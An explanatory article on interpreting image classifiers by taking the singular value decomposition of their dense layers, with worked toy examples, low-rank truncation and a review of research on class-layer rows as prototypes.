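# Interpreting image classifiers through the singular value decomposition of their fully connected layers

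## Dense layers in image classifiers and the singular value decomposition

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a probability for each class in a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which are long chains of simple numerical operations. These networks have adjustable numbers called weights, often tens of millions of them, and a training procedure tunes the weights until the network labels its example images well. Most of these networks have one or more dense layers, also called fully connected layers, near the end of the chain. Each output of a dense layer is a weighted sum of all the layer's inputs plus a constant called the bias.

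The weights of a dense layer form a matrix, a rectangular table of numbers, so researchers can analyze them with the singular value decomposition (SVD). The SVD splits a matrix into a ranked series of components. Each component links one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs, and its singular value gives the strength of the link. Researchers who decompose the dense layers of trained classifiers hope to find in these components what the network has learned about its classes.

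### One image, from pixels to probabilities

VGG-16, a network from the Visual Geometry Group at Oxford, is a convenient example because its design is regular. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, trained it and related networks on 1.3 million images in 1000 classes from the ImageNet collection. The input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. The only preprocessing is to subtract the training set's average colour from each pixel.

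The image then passes through 13 convolutional layers. Each layer has a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights. In VGG-16, each filter is three pixels wide, three pixels high and as deep as the layer's input. The first layer's input has three channels (red, green and blue), so each of its filters has 27 weights. The layer places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products and a bias, and records the sum. It then moves the filter by one pixel and repeats this. The sum is large where the patch resembles the pattern in the filter. Each filter produces a grid of sums, called a channel. The first layer's 64 filters therefore produce 64 channels, which become the second layer's input.

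After every convolutional layer, a function called ReLU replaces each negative number with zero. At five points in the network, max-pooling keeps only the largest number in each two-by-two block of a channel, which halves the channel's width and height. Together, the five halvings reduce the width and height from 224 to 7, while the number of channels grows to 512. The convolutional part therefore outputs 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 numbers for each image.

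Written out as one long list, these numbers are the feature vector *h* that goes into the first dense layer. A dense layer computes

z = W h + b

where W is the weight matrix, with one row per output and one column per input feature, and b is the list of biases. Row by row, this means that output *k* is the inner product of row *k* with *h* (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up) plus the bias *b*ₖ. VGG-16 does this three times. The first two dense layers have 4096 outputs each, with a ReLU after each of them, and their outputs serve as the feature vector for the layer that follows. The third, the class layer, has 1000 outputs, one per class. Its outputs are the logits, or raw scores, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

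pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₀₀₀))

Softmax ranks the classes in the same order as their logits. It depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

### How many dense layers, and how large

AlexNet, the 2012 network whose design VGG set out to improve, also ends in three dense layers. Later networks mostly dropped the hidden ones, an idea that goes back to *Network In Network* (2013). That paper proposed replacing dense layers with global average pooling, which reduces each channel of the last convolutional layer to its average, on the grounds that stacked dense layers tend to overfit. In its design, each channel stood for one class and the averages went straight into softmax, so no dense layer remained. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) kept the averaging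 in its ResNet family but added one 1000-way dense layer after it. In ResNet-50, the 50-layer version, the last convolutional layer has 2048 channels, so the class layer is a 1000 × 2048 matrix.

The sizes can be checked in the code of PyTorch, a software library that distributes trained copies of all three networks. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.alexnet* (a slightly later variant of the 2012 design), *Source code for torchvision.models.vgg* and *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet* list total parameters (weights and biases) of 61.1 million for AlexNet, 138.4 million for VGG-16 and 25.6 million for ResNet-50. The shares in the last column below are based on these totals.

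| Network | Hidden dense layers (outputs × inputs) | Class layer (outputs × inputs) | Dense layers' share of all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 4096 × 9216 and 4096 × 4096 | 1000 × 4096 | 96% |
| VGG-16 | 4096 × 25,088 and 4096 × 4096 | 1000 × 4096 | 89% |
| ResNet-50 | none | 1000 × 2048 | 8% |

An analysis of dense layers covers more of the computation in AlexNet and VGG-16 than in ResNet-50. In AlexNet and VGG-16, the dense matrices hold nearly all the weights, and a good deal of processing happens between the last convolution and the logits. ResNet-50 has only one dense matrix, which performs a small final step after the convolutional layers have built the features.

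The two designs also give their dense layers different information. Each row in VGG-16's first dense layer has a separate weight for each of the 49 positions in each of the 512 channels, so it can respond to where in the image a pattern occurs. ResNet-50's class layer receives each channel's average over all positions, so its rows can respond only to how much of each channel's pattern the image contains overall.

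### Definition of the decomposition

Let W have *m* rows (outputs) and *n* columns (features). The SVD writes it as a product of three matrices:

W = U S Vᵀ

The columns of V are the right singular vectors v₁, v₂, …, which are directions in feature space. The columns of U are the left singular vectors u₁, u₂, …, which are patterns of outputs. Both sets are orthonormal, meaning that every vector has length one and is perpendicular to the others in its set. S has zeros off its diagonal, which holds the singular values in descending order, s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. The raised T means that V's rows and columns are exchanged. Every matrix has such a decomposition, whatever its shape.

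What ties the three together is the relation W vᵢ = sᵢ uᵢ. If the input is exactly the direction vᵢ, the output is exactly the pattern uᵢ, stretched or shrunk by the factor sᵢ. Geometrically, the matrix turns the sphere of all feature vectors of length one into an ellipsoid, and the singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes. One singular value with its two vectors makes up one component, and the matrix is the sum of its components. For a feature vector *h* this gives

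W h = s₁ (v₁·h) u₁ + s₂ (v₂·h) u₂ + …

The layer in effect takes the component of *h* along each right singular vector, multiplies it by the corresponding singular value, and adds that multiple of the matching left singular vector to the output. The bias then adds the same vector to the output for every image.

The rank of W is the number of its nonzero singular values. It can't exceed the smaller of *m* and *n*, so each of the three class layers in the table has at most 1000 components that affect the logits. ResNet-50's features have 2048 dimensions, so the null space of its class layer has at least 1048 dimensions, and changing *h* within that space doesn't change any logit.

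In a toy example with two classes, two features and no bias, the weight matrix has the row (2, 1) for "cat" and the row (1, 2) for "dog". The first component has singular value 3, and both of its singular vectors are (1, 1)/√2. It measures the sum of the two features and raises both logits equally. The second component has singular value 1, and both of its singular vectors are (1, −1)/√2. It measures the difference between the features and raises the cat logit by as much as it lowers the dog logit. For an image with h = (3, 1), the first component contributes 6 to each logit, and the second contributes +1 to "cat" and −1 to "dog". The logits are therefore 7 and 5, which give probabilities of about 88% and 12%.

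The smaller component produces all of the preference for "cat". Removing it leaves the classifier at 50% for each class, while removing the larger one doesn't change the probabilities, because softmax ignores any amount that every logit shares. The example is deliberately extreme, but it shows that ranking components by singular value doesn't necessarily rank them by usefulness. A large singular value means that W stretches a direction a lot, but whether the stretch helps to tell classes apart depends on the left singular vector.

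The singular vectors are partly arbitrary. If (uᵢ, vᵢ) is a valid pair, so is (−uᵢ, −vᵢ), because the minus signs cancel in the product, and which pair a computer returns depends on the algorithm. Whether a component is "for" or "against" cats therefore has meaning only once the sign of the feature direction is fixed. If two singular values are exactly equal, the decomposition determines only the plane that their vectors span, and any perpendicular pair in that plane is equally valid. In trained networks, exact ties are more a theoretical concern than a practical one.

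In all three networks a ReLU precedes the class layer, so the feature vector that layer receives has no negative entries. Right singular vectors usually mix positive and negative entries, because they are perpendicular to each other, and two vectors without negative entries can be perpendicular only if no feature is nonzero in both. A real image's feature vector can therefore have a larger or smaller inner product with such a direction, but it can never point exactly along it.

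### Named rows and unnamed rows

Each row of a class layer's weight matrix W corresponds to a named class, so a left singular vector of ResNet-50's class layer has 1000 entries, each labeled with a class. Sorting the entries shows which classes are at the two ends. If dog breeds cluster at one end and trucks at the other, the matching feature direction raises the scores of dogs relative to those of trucks, or the reverse if the sign is flipped. We can see this from the weights without looking at any images. Each class's logit is just the sum of the components' contributions, plus the bias.

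The rows of a hidden dense layer's weight matrix correspond to neurons, whose order is arbitrary. In VGG-16, swapping two rows of the first dense matrix, along with their biases, and the matching two columns of the second does not change the function the network computes. A left singular vector of the first dense layer is therefore a list of 4096 unlabelled numbers. The layer also adds the components' contributions together before applying a ReLU, which sets negative sums to zero, so what one component passes on to the next layer depends on what the others contribute for the same image.

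The columns in both kinds of layer correspond to features that the earlier layers learned. These features have no names, so one has to look at images to determine what a right singular vector responds to.

### From compression to interpretation

The SVD has been used for longer to make neural networks smaller. Psichogios and Ungar used it in 1994 to select a network's structure automatically, and *Exploiting Linear Structure Within Convolutional Networks for Efficient Evaluation* (2014) describes how to speed up a trained network by truncation, keeping only the *t* largest singular values. *Fast R-CNN* (2015), which describes a system that finds objects in images, replaced a dense layer of *u* × *v* weights with two thinner ones of *t*(*u* + *v*) weights in total. According to *Domain-adaptive deep network compression* (2017), this cut the layers to a quarter of their size and lowered the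 detection score by 0.3 points. In *Smooth Model Compression without Fine-Tuning* (2025), Runkel, Kuete Meli and colleagues trained a small ResNet to have smoothly varying weights, then removed 70% of its parameters. Without retraining, the network still reached up to 91% accuracy on a ten-class task.

To compress a network, one needs to know only how many components it can lose. Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, ask what the remaining components represent. They propose studying a dense layer by decomposing its weight matrix, which in effect means studying the correlations between the rows. This would show what they call the dynamics of the map, meaning which feature directions it amplifies and which it suppresses. They present this as already mathematically possible for dense layers, and spend most of the paper extending it to convolutional filters.

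They call sᵢ(vᵢ·h), the coefficient of uᵢ in the sum above, the signal of an input in the direction vᵢ. The signal is positive when the input correlates positively with the direction and negative when it correlates negatively. The layer multiplies this correlation by the singular value sᵢ, which strengthens or weakens it, before passing it on. "Correlation" here means an inner product between two lists of weights or features, not the correlation coefficient of statistics, which also involves subtracting averages and dividing by standard deviations.

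Praggastis and colleagues start from the weights because they object to how much interpretability research begins with concepts that people have chosen in advance. Concept Activation Vectors, for example, measure how sensitive a model is to a concept that the researcher has defined. Praggastis and colleagues grant that this is a powerful way to verify that a model recognises something known to matter. But they argue that requiring a trustworthy model's internal features to match known concepts assumes we already know everything meaningful in the images. A network might separate two classes by a property that nobody has thought to name but that is still a legitimate basis for the decision. They want to find out what the model relies on first, and only then connect it to something a human can recognise.

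A layer's linear step is exactly the sum of its components, but this does not establish that the components with the largest singular values are the right units for explaining a classifier. The paper bases that claim on a belief that these basic correlations drive the model's success. Two earlier lines of work encouraged this belief. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli had shown that a shallow network learns the hierarchy of categories in its data as it trains, and that its singular vectors and values capture that hierarchy. Martin and Mahoney had found that the spread of singular values in dense layers correlates with how well a network has trained.

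Praggastis and colleagues also report contrary evidence from Bau and co-workers, who compared a network's individual channels with random rotations of them and found that representations closer to the original channels were more meaningful. This counts against the idea that any set of perpendicular directions is as good as any other, and it gives a reason to look at single neurons or channels, since ReLU acts on those one at a time. Praggastis and colleagues reply that singular vectors, unlike random rotations, are shaped by training, and that a feature has to be scaled up to survive later layers. They cite a result by Dittmer, King and Maass that ReLU dampens signals, so that only inputs aligned with the top singular directions persist. This argument applies to hidden layers but not to a class layer, where no ReLU follows and the case for the SVD has to rest on the rows and how they relate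 to one another.

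## How the decomposition expresses correlations between rows

Two rows of a class layer's weight matrix are related through their inner product, and the SVD splits every such inner product into one part per component. A layer with four classes, three features and no biases is small enough to check by hand:

| Class | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| dog | 2 | −1 | 0 |
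| car | −2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| truck | −2 | 0 | −0.5 |

Feature 1 raises the logits of both animals and lowers those of both vehicles. Feature 2 separates cat from dog, and feature 3 separates car from truck more weakly. A real network's features wouldn't line up this neatly with differences between classes, and those in the rotated example below don't either.

### The Gram matrix and its eigenvectors

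Multiplying W by its transpose gives the Gram matrix WWᵀ, the table of inner products between all pairs of rows. The entry for cat and dog is 2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) + 0 × 0 = 3. The whole table is:

| | cat | dog | car | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **cat** | 5 | 3 | −4 | −4 |
| **dog** | 3 | 5 | −4 | −4 |
| **car** | −4 | −4 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| **truck** | −4 | −4 | 3.75 | 4.25 |

The diagonal holds the squared length of each row. Each other entry is the change in one class's logit when we add another class's row to an image's feature vector. For example, adding the cat row raises the cat logit by 5 and the dog logit by 3, and lowers each vehicle logit by 4.

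To see what the SVD has to do with this table, substitute W = U S Vᵀ:

WWᵀ = (U S Vᵀ)(V Sᵀ Uᵀ) = U S² Uᵀ

The columns of V are orthonormal, so VᵀV is the identity matrix and drops out. S² is shorthand for SSᵀ, a diagonal matrix of squared singular values. Multiplying both sides by a left singular vector gives

WWᵀ uᵢ = sᵢ² uᵢ

An eigenvector of a square matrix is a vector that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scale factor. The left singular vectors of W are eigenvectors of the matrix of inner products between W's rows, and the squared singular values are the corresponding eigenvalues.

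Take the pattern (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), which is positive for animals and negative for vehicles. The cat row of the Gram matrix turns it into 2.5 + 1.5 + 2 + 2 = 8, which is 16 times the pattern's own entry for cat. The other three rows give the same factor of 16, so the singular value is 4. The full decomposition has three components:

| Component | Singular value | Left singular vector (cat, dog, car, truck) | Right singular vector |
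|---|---|---|---|
| animals vs. vehicles | 4 | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| cat vs. dog | 1.41 | (0.71, −0.71, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| car vs. truck | 0.71 | (0, 0, 0.71, −0.71) | (0, 0, 1) |

The remaining eigenvector of the 4 × 4 table is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Its eigenvalue is zero because the four rows of W add up to zero. So no image can raise all four logits together, and raising them equally wouldn't change the softmax output anyway.

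Written out entry by entry, the equation WWᵀ = U S² Uᵀ shows where each inner product comes from:

(row j)·(row k) = s₁² u₁[j] u₁[k] + s₂² u₂[j] u₂[k] + …

Here u₁[j] is the entry for class *j* in the left singular vector u₁. For cat and dog, the animals-vs.-vehicles component contributes 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 4 and the cat-vs.-dog component contributes −1, for a total of 3. The two rows are similar because both classes are animals, but the smaller component reduces that similarity. For car and truck, the animals-vs.-vehicles component contributes 4 and the car-vs.-truck component contributes −0.25, for a total of 3.75. In this sense, decomposing a dense layer amounts to studying correlations between its rows, as Praggastis and colleagues propose.

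The right singular vectors follow from the left ones through vᵢ = Wᵀuᵢ / sᵢ, so each is a weighted sum of the class rows. For animals vs. vehicles, adding the cat and dog rows and subtracting the car and truck rows gives (8, 0, 0), a vector along feature 1.

### Three measures of similarity

"Correlation" in this literature usually means an inner product, but two other measures are close relatives. van Dongen and Enright (2012), in *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations*, set out how they are connected. Cosine similarity is the inner product divided by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on the angle between them. The Pearson correlation is the cosine after subtracting from each vector the average of its own entries. Both lie between −1 and 1. For the example they come out as follows:

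| Pair of rows | Inner product | Cosine | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 3 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| car, truck | 3.75 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| cat, car | −4 | −0.87 | −0.94 |
| cat, truck | −4 | −0.87 | −0.72 |
| dog, car | −4 | −0.87 | −0.87 |
| dog, truck | −4 | −0.87 | −1.00 |

All four animal–vehicle pairs have the same inner product and the same cosine, but their Pearson correlations range from −0.72 to almost −1. This spread comes from subtracting each row's average over the three features, not from anything about the classes. The classifier never performs this subtraction.

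The SVD depends on the inner products between rows, so the lengths of the rows matter as well as their angles. If we double the cat row to (4, 2, 0), every cosine in the table stays the same, but the largest singular value rises from 4 to 5.43, and its left singular vector changes from (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) to about (0.80, 0.31, −0.36, −0.36). This vector contrasted animals and vehicles evenly before the change, and now it mostly represents the cat class. A decomposition of the angles alone requires scaling all rows to the same length first, which changes the classifier, because longer rows produce larger logits.

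Papers also differ in which matrix they call the correlation matrix. Praggastis and colleagues use the term for WWᵀ, whereas *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) uses it for WᵀW. With outputs as rows, WᵀW holds the inner products between columns, so it compares features instead of classes. The two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so either works for studying the distribution of singular values. The choice matters for a study of singular vectors, because the eigenvectors of WWᵀ are the left singular vectors of W, while those of WᵀW are the right singular vectors. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) adds "uncentered" to the name to show that the averages have not been subtracted.

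### Splitting a logit into components

The same decomposition applies to single images. Since the output Wh is the sum of the terms sᵢ (vᵢ·h) uᵢ, taking the entry for class *k* from each term and adding the bias gives that class's logit:

zₖ = bₖ + s₁ (v₁·h) u₁[k] + s₂ (v₂·h) u₂[k] + …

Each term is a product of three numbers: how strongly the layer amplifies a direction, how much of that direction the image has, and how the direction bears on class *k*. For an image with h = (1, 0.5, 0), the terms are:

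| Component | cat | dog | car | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animals vs. vehicles | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| cat vs. dog | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| car vs. truck | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Logit** | **2.5** | **1.5** | **−2** | **−2** |

Softmax turns these logits into probabilities of about 72% for cat, 26% for dog and 0.8% for each vehicle.

Which component accounts for the answer "cat" depends on the alternative. The cat logit exceeds the truck logit by 4.5, of which the animals-vs.-vehicles component supplies 4. It exceeds the dog logit by 1, and there the same component supplies nothing, because it adds 2 to both. So the largest term in a logit isn't necessarily the reason why that class won. It is safer to compare two classes, which means subtracting their entries component by component:

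zₖ − zⱼ = (bₖ − bⱼ) + Σ sᵢ (vᵢ·h)(uᵢ[k] − uᵢ[j])

### The same classifier with mixed features

So far each contrast has had a feature of its own, and one could have read the components off the columns of W. Now rotate the first two features by 45 degrees. The new feature 1 is the old feature 1 minus the old feature 2, divided by √2, and the new feature 2 is their sum divided by √2. The weights become:

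| Class | New feature 1 | New feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.71 | 2.12 | 0 |
| dog | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0 |
| car | −1.41 | −1.41 | 0.5 |
| truck | −1.41 | −1.41 | −0.5 |

Both new features favour animals over vehicles, and they separate cat from dog in opposite directions, so each mixes the two contrasts. Someone who inspected the features one at a time might call new feature 1 "mostly dog" and new feature 2 "mostly cat" and miss the broad animal direction they share.

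The rotation changes only the right singular vectors. The one for animals vs. vehicles is now (0.71, 0.71, 0), and the one for cat vs. dog is (−0.71, 0.71, 0). The singular values and left singular vectors stay the same because the rotation R doesn't change the Gram matrix. The new weight matrix is WRᵀ, and since RᵀR is the identity, its Gram matrix is WRᵀRWᵀ = WWᵀ. The image from the last example becomes (0.35, 1.06, 0) and gets the same logits.

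The rotation also leaves the cosines between rows unchanged. Ounissi, Jävergård and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Optimal Post-processing of Synthetic Data for Pearson Correlation Matching*, along with a converse: if two sets of linearly independent vectors have the same cosines, one set is a rotated copy of the other, apart from the lengths of the individual vectors. A table of cosines between rows therefore determines how the rows lie relative to each other, but not which features they use. The rotation can change the Pearson correlation, however. For cat and dog, it drops from 0.65 to 0.14 even though the classifier's output stays the same for every image, which is a good reason not to use Pearson correlation to compare class rows.

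The SVD does not always recover the contrasts that a person would name. If the car and truck rows had +1 and −1 for feature 3, the cat-vs.-dog and car-vs.-truck components would both have a singular value of 1.41. The pattern (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), which groups cats with cars against dogs with trucks, would then be just as valid a left singular vector as cat vs. dog. When two singular values are close but not equal, a small change in the weights can replace the two separate contrasts with mixtures of them. The plane spanned by the two vectors is then more reliable than either vector.

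### Low-rank approximation and lost distinctions

Truncating the SVD means keeping the *t* largest singular values and setting the rest to zero. Eckart and Young (1936) showed in *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank* that this gives the closest matrix of rank *t* to the original, measured by the sum of squared differences over all entries. The remaining squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values. The solution is unique unless the last singular value kept equals the first one dropped. The problem came from psychology, where factor theory held that a few underlying abilities could approximately account for a table of people's scores on a set of tests. In matrix terms, this means that a matrix of low rank comes close to the table.

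Roughgarden and Valiant (2017), in *The Singular Value Decomposition (SVD) and Low-Rank Matrix Approximations*, give an intuition for why this works. A rank-one approximation has to place every row on a single line through the origin. The best approximation for a given line projects each row onto it, so the error is the part of each row perpendicular to the line. Minimising this error is the same as maximising the total squared length of the projections, which the line through v₁ does. With *t* dimensions, the best choice is the space that v₁ to vₜ span.

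In the four-class example, the squared entries of W add up to 18.5, which the three components divide into 16, 2 and 0.5. Truncation has these effects:

| Components kept | Rows after truncation | Squared error | Classes with identical rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three | unchanged | 0 | none |
| animals vs. vehicles, cat vs. dog | cat (2, 1, 0), dog (2, −1, 0), car and truck (−2, 0, 0) | 0.5 | car and truck |
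| animals vs. vehicles | cat and dog (2, 0, 0), car and truck (−2, 0, 0) | 2.5 | cat and dog; car and truck |

Dropping the smallest component removes less than 3% of the sum of squared weights, but it makes the car and truck rows identical, so every image gets the same logit for both classes. (With biases, the two logits would differ by the same amount for every image.) With only the largest component left, the image with h = (1, 0.5, 0) gets 49% for cat and 49% for dog.

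Truncating the decomposition makes the rows of two classes identical when their entries agree in every left singular vector that is kept. Exact agreement is unlikely in a layer with 1000 classes, but rows can still move close together. The squared distance between the rows of classes *j* and *k* is the sum of sᵢ²(uᵢ[j] − uᵢ[k])² over the components kept, so we can compute which pairs a given truncation will bring together before applying it.

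Roughgarden and Valiant mention a rule of thumb of choosing *t* so that the singular values kept add up to perhaps ten times the sum of those dropped. Here the two largest add up to only 7.7 times the smallest, so the rule would keep all three. A criterion based on squared weights, such as keeping 95% of the total, would drop the car-vs.-truck component.

The theorem guarantees the best approximation to the weights, but not necessarily to the classifier. For example, keeping feature 1 and replacing features 2 and 3 by their average also gives a rank-two matrix, with rows (2, 0.5, 0.5), (2, −0.5, −0.5), (−2, 0.25, 0.25) and (−2, −0.25, −0.25). Its squared error is 1.25, more than twice that of truncation, yet all four rows remain distinct. Keeping the rows distinct doesn't make it a better classifier, though. For h = (0, 0, 2), the original layer gives logits of 0, 0, 1 and −1 and picks "car",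 whereas this replacement picks "cat". The truncated layer gives four zeros for the same image, so all four classes tie.

That image lies entirely along the weakest direction. The Eckart–Young criterion doesn't account for this because it depends only on W, not on the feature vectors that images produce. Removing the car-vs.-truck component would leave every choice between cat and dog unchanged if the test images were all cats and dogs, but it would leave the layer unable to distinguish the images if they were all cars and trucks.

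When truncation removes everything after component *t*, the vector of logits can't move by more than sₜ₊₁ times the length of *h*. With h = (0, 0, 2), the logits move by exactly this limit, 0.71 × 2 ≈ 1.41. *Low-Rank Compression of Pretrained Models via Randomized Subspace Iteration* (2026) extends this kind of bound through softmax, proving that the change in class probabilities is bounded by the spectral error, which is the largest factor by which the discarded part of W can stretch any vector. A small bound protects confident predictions, but a slight shift can still change the top class when the prediction is close.

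Broad distinctions come first in the example because the hand-picked weights give them the largest singular values. A theory of learning suggests when the same order should arise without hand-picked weights.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, analysed networks without ReLUs that learn to list the properties of items such as a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. They decomposed the table of correlations between items and properties in the training data. Its components include a strong contrast between animals and plants and weaker contrasts between birds and fish and between flowers and trees. A network with at least two layers of weights, starting from small random values, learns each component in a time roughly inversely proportional to its singular value. Partway through training, it therefore resembles a truncated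 version of the fully trained network. It predicts to some extent that a salmon can fly, because it has learned that salmon and canaries are both animals but not yet what distinguishes them.

The order depends on the data. Saxe and colleagues also construct a hierarchy in which intermediate categories differ so sharply that they get larger singular values than the broad ones. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) lists the alignment of the network's weights with the singular vectors of the data as an assumption of this theory. Unlike lists of properties, an image classifier's labels make "cat" no more similar to "dog" than to "truck", so any grouping of animals in a class layer has to come from the features that the images produce.

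Eckart and Young were cautious about treating components as real causes. They asked when one could interpret the components of a score table as independent abilities, and suggested giving the same tests to two groups of people to see whether both tables yield the same test patterns. The equivalent check for a class layer would be to split the features into two sets and compare the left singular vectors computed from each.

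## What rows and singular vectors say about classes

For feature vectors of a given length, the logit for a class is largest when the vector points in the same direction as that class's row. We can therefore think of the row as a prototype, a kind of ideal feature vector for the class, and several experiments support this view. There is much less evidence on whether the singular vectors of the same matrix correspond to meaningful groups of classes, and the two main theories of how a class layer develops conflict on this point.

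### Rows as prototypes

If a row is a prototype, its direction alone should be enough to recognise the class. Méndez, Confalonieri and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes*, tested this on five networks trained on the 21,841 classes of ImageNet-21K. They took the rows for the 1000 ImageNet-1K classes from each network's class layer and classified the ImageNet-1K validation images in two ways. One classifier used the ordinary logits. The other picked the class whose row had the highest cosine similarity with the feature vector, ignoring the biases and the lengths of the rows.

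| Network | Type | Accuracy with logits (%) | Accuracy with cosines (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | convolutional | 83.29 | 82.67 | 0.62 |
| CAFormer | hybrid | 80.81 | 80.28 | 0.53 |
| ConvFormer | convolutional | 80.76 | 80.08 | 0.68 |
| BEiT | transformer | 82.71 | 82.10 | 0.61 |
| TinyViT | transformer | 82.31 | 81.30 | 1.01 |

ConvNeXt and ConvFormer are convolutional networks, although Méndez and colleagues list ConvFormer as a hybrid. Transformers divide an image into patches and use an operation called attention to compute each patch's features partly from the other patches. CAFormer combines convolutions with attention. The loss is about one point or less in all five, so the class layer relies almost entirely on the directions of the rows.

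That experiment compares rows with images, whereas the SVD depends on how the rows lie relative to each other. Méndez and colleagues also examined these relations, comparing them with those between text embeddings of the class names. A text embedding is a list of numbers that a language encoder computes from a text. They used the encoder from CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. For each class, they found the 3, 5 or 10 nearest other classes among the rows and among the text embeddings, and measured how far the two sets agreed. They then did the same with averaged image features in place of rows. The rows agreed with the text embeddings better than the averaged features did, even when each average covered all 50 validation images of a class. They ran this comparison on BEiT, a transformer, so it's only indirect evidence about convolutional networks.

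In *Global Semantic Consistency for Zero-Shot Learning*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) trained a convolutional network from scratch on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. They plotted the rows of its class layer with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points on a plane and tries to keep near neighbours together. Bicycle landed next to motorcycle, oak next to maple and leopard next to tiger. The plot is more an illustration than a measurement, since it comes with no score for how well the neighbours match.

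Since rows and names have similar neighbourhoods, it may be possible to predict a class's row from its name. *CAST* (Heyden, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) does this with ridge regression, which fits a linear map by least squares and penalises large coefficients. The method fits a map from the CLIP text embeddings of a classifier's known classes to their rows, then applies it to the embedding of a new class's description. This produces a row for the new class without any images of it. On standard benchmarks, the method matches or beats earlier ones that also use no images. Accuracy falls as more of the new class's text embedding lies outside the span of the known classes' embeddings.

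This works only if differences between rows follow differences between descriptions fairly regularly. That is closer to a claim about directions in feature space than the cosine experiment is. But the regression can fit any directions that are predictable from the text, and these needn't be the singular vectors of the class layer, let alone the ones with the largest singular values.

### Why broad distinctions can come first

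The theory of Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli gives a reason to expect meaningful singular vectors, at least in networks without ReLUs. These networks learn the strong components of their training data first. When the data are hierarchical, the strong components are the broad distinctions, which follows from the similarities between items.

The canary, salmon, oak and rose from their example can each be described by a list of properties. Suppose, for illustration, that the inner product of an item's list with itself is 1, with the list of the other member of its kingdom 0.6, and with the list of either member of the other kingdom 0.2. The matrix of these inner products is a Gram matrix, so its eigenvalues are the squared singular values of the table of items and properties. The pattern that is +1 for animals and −1 for plants has the eigenvalue 1 + 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.2. The pattern that is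 +1 for the canary, −1 for the salmon and 0 for the plants has the eigenvalue 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

If the similarities are *a*, *b* and *c* instead of 1, 0.6 and 0.2, the two eigenvalues are *a* + *b* − 2*c* and *a* − *b*. The broad contrast is stronger exactly when *b* is greater than *c*, that is, when items resemble members of their own group more than outsiders. Saxe and colleagues obtain the same ordering for larger trees. In their model, each property passes down an evolutionary tree and has a small chance of changing along every branch. The singular vectors then match the splits in the tree, and the singular values decrease from the broadest splits to the finest.

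In their solution, when training starts from small random weights, the last layer ends up with the same left singular vectors as the data, and its singular values are the square roots of the data's. In the example, the data's singular values are 1.10 for animals vs. plants and 0.63 for canary vs. salmon. The last layer's are 1.05 and 0.80, so the broad contrast still ranks higher, but by less.

The staged learning depends on depth. A network with a single layer of weights learns all components in about the same time, so training a new class layer on fixed features shouldn't produce stages.

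An image classifier's labels are usually one-hot, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other, so they contain no hierarchy. Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis (2023) show in *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset* that a hierarchy can come from the images instead. With one-hot labels, each row of the table of correlations between labels and pixels is the average image of one class, up to a scale factor. The table's components therefore reflect how much the average images resemble each other, and they again run from broader to finer distinctions.

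Pinson and colleagues worked out the theory for a small convolutional network with one filter as large as the image, one dense layer and no ReLU. They trained this network on four classes of CIFAR-10: airplanes, automobiles, birds and cats. After they subtracted the overall average image, three components remained, and the network learned them one at a time, in order of singular value. The convolution changed how quickly the network learned each component and filtered out all but the component's most prominent spatial frequencies (the rates at which brightness varies across the image). They conclude that a convolutional layer is too constrained to take on the full structure of the data, unlike the weights of a fully connected linear network.

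A more realistic network, with four convolutional layers, two dense layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, also learned the components of CIFAR-10 in ordered stages. It learned them later than an otherwise similar network without ReLUs or max-pooling. Both ended up with the same singular values, but the network with ReLUs had the lower loss. Its advantage must have come from something these singular values don't capture. Pinson and colleagues suspect it came from aspects of the data that averaging over images removes.

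This is also hard to apply to a class layer because the singular values in these experiments describe how the inputs correlate with the network's predictions. They match the singular values of the weights only under special conditions. Saxe and colleagues assume that the inputs are uncorrelated with each other and have equal variance. Without that assumption, the order can reverse.

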